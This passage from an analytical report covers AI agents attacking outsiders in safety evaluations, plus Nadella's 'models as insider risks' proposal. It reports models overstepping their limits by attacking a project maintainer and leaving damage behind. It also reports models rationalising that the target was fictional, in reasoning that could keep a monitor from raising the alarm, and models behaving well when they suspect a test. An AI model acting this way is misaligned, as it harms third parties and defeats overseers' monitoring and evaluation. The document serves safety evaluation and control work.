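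This makes the innocent explanation unlikely. It also means that a firm can't fix such behaviour just by giving the agent better information, which would have been very hard to learn any other way. The replay also suggests that interviewing agents is a poor way to screen them. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said that attacking would harm a real person. For three of the five, this gap between answers and actions nearly vanished when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real. Of the seven models compared, only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked.

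Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. One was that his project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, as a great many real projects do. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model, and every one supported carrying on. The researchers suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training and call their evidence indirect.

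If they are right, records are less useful than they seem, because a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning finds a calm explanation of why the target is fictional. Anthropic concluded after one of its own incidents that such an explanation would probably have kept its monitor from raising the alarm.

Replaying also gives only a rough estimate of how often a model attacks, since three attacks in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3 and 31 per cent. When models in the replays gave up the attack, they typically left in place what they had already done to the maintainer's project, so a firm that pauses an agent still has to look for what it left behind.

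### Tests that models recognise

The same researchers then built 100 new simulated hacking exercises in which a model could try to attack an outsider, and ran eight models through them several times.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
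| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom have different explanations. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be difficult. That difficulty held GPT-5.5 back, and it might disappear with a more capable model or an easier target.

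Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better. Anthropic may have fixed the problem, or the newer models may have behaved well because they suspected that they were being checked. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test of its conduct in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which one accounts for the improvement.

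A different suspicion distorts the results the other way. In 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a correct statement that the replies it was getting were fabricated, so it might be more careful with a real target. The researchers still count its attacks against it because its instructions ruled them out even inside the exercise, and they recommend that other testers do the same. Models sometimes reach this conclusion wrongly. OpenAI has reported that its models show signs of believing they are in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of real internal use, so bad behaviour in a suspected simulation is also evidence of how they might behave in real work.

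Suppose the building firm's model would pay a persuasive forger in 1 per cent of real cases, but it recognises nine in ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. A thousand tests would produce one bad payment instead of ten, so the firm would measure a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. Running a million tests would only make that wrong estimate more precise.

Better tests are possible. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes test runs that none of the models examined could reliably tell from real use. Those were earlier models, and the newest ones seem harder to fool. A firm has an advantage over a government laboratory because it owns years of genuine invoices and emails. It can replay a past month's records with one forged invoice added, which leaves little for a model to find suspicious.

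### Models as insiders

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat AI models as they treat powerful employees, who may make mistakes or come under someone else's influence without being malicious. He wrote that the controls on what a model can reach should sit outside the model. Every meaningful action should leave a record that nobody can alter, no model should verify its own work, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Nadella also wrote that companies should assume from the start that the model is compromised, and should disclose failures to the people affected.

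The comparison helps because it makes the model's character less important. A bank does not need to settle whether its treasurer is honest before it limits what he can sign. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) points out that a brilliant analyst gets no signing rights on the treasury account, because ability and authority are separate questions. Many firms answer both at once when they connect an agent to their systems. The AISI results support Nadella on this and on his remark that visible reasoning is necessary but can't be relied on. A network sensor caught Mythos 5, while the model's reasoning would have given it an excuse.

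But the word "insider" can mislead, because companies manage human insiders partly through the fear of dismissal and through colleagues who notice that someone has changed, and neither carries over to agents. Nadella's list includes neither, so the proposal is sounder than its title. A security department that took the title literally might extend its existing insider programme to agents and find that half of it doesn't apply to them.

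Copies of a model also share its flaws, unlike insiders, who are separate people. Nadella asks for a mixture of models, which helps, but even models from different companies make many of the same errors.

He also writes that a provider's assurances do not relieve the user of responsibility. That is sound advice for users, but as a rule for dividing blame it would suit companies that sell models, including Microsoft. Microsoft also sells the kind of control layer he recommends, as Fortune (2026) pointed out about a similar essay of his in July. These interests don't make the engineering worse, but they are a reason for firms not to read the essay as a neutral account of who should pay when an agent robs someone.

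The comparison is perhaps most misleading about trust. An employer learns about a clerk over years and gives her more access as she earns it. This has its own dangers, since fraudsters with more than ten years' service caused a median loss of $200,000, compared with $50,000 for those in their first year, but the clerk remains the same person. A model's good record applies only to the version that earned it. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders 200 times as often as its update, Mythos 5.1. The next update may make the model's behavior worse, and in many firms it will arrive overnight with all of the previous version's permissions.
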